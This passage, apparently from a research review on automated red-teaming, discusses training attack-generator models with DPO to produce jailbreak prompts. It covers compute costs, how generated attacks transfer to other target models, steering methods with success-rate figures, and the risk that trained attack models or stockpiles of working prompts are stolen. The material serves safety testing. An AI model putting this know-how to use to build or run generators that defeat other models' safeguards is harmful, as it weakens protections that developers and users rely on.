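Computation may not be the main obstacle to DPO. If each output, including its reasoning, averages 350 tokens, training once on 18,000 pairs (2,000 for each of nine policies) would take roughly half the computation that the attack model needs to write 280,000 proposals. But training needs much more memory, and someone has to collect the successes first. The mixed recipe starts from 45,000 of them, though the tester can also use these directly.

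The need to retrain the generator is a bigger concern. Hu and colleagues' transfer results suggest that a new policy needn't require immediate retraining, but a new target might. Kwon and colleagues tested their generators' prompts on four other models without retraining. On the original target, Stable-GFlowNet had found 134 unique attacks and the prompting baseline had found 21. The counts were 35 and 24 on Gemma 3 4B and 90 and 78 on gpt-oss-20B, differences small enough to be chance. Stable-GFlowNet kept a large lead on Qwen3 4B, with 37 attacks to the baseline's 4.

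A tester might be able to train a generator once and then steer it with guidance or seen-example reference, but Hu and colleagues' tables include no results for either control on a fine-tuned generator. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red responds well to examples and general guidance, which is encouraging, but they give no figures. Guidance seems the less promising addition. At α = 0.2, it lowered plain prompting's ASR by 40% and raised fidelity by 4.8%. Adding fidelity pairs to the generator trained without near-duplicates lowered its ASR by 8% and raised fidelity by 16%. Seen-example reference could be more useful if fine-tuning on the plain instruction hasn't made the model worse at following the request for a new topic.

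Others can also steal or misuse a trained attack model. Hu and colleagues don't plan to release their fine-tuned weights if doing so would materially increase attack capability. If reproducing the results requires the weights, they would consider giving access only to researchers who verify their identity and accept restrictions on use. They also print only a few example prompts, from categories they consider less sensitive.

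Withholding the weights offers limited protection, because the code is public and the starting model is open. An attacker would still have to repeat the sampling and training, which takes hardware and some skill. Training-free methods produce no special weights, so the tester has none to guard but also can't slow an attacker by withholding them. Both approaches leave the tester with thousands of working prompts, which also need protection.
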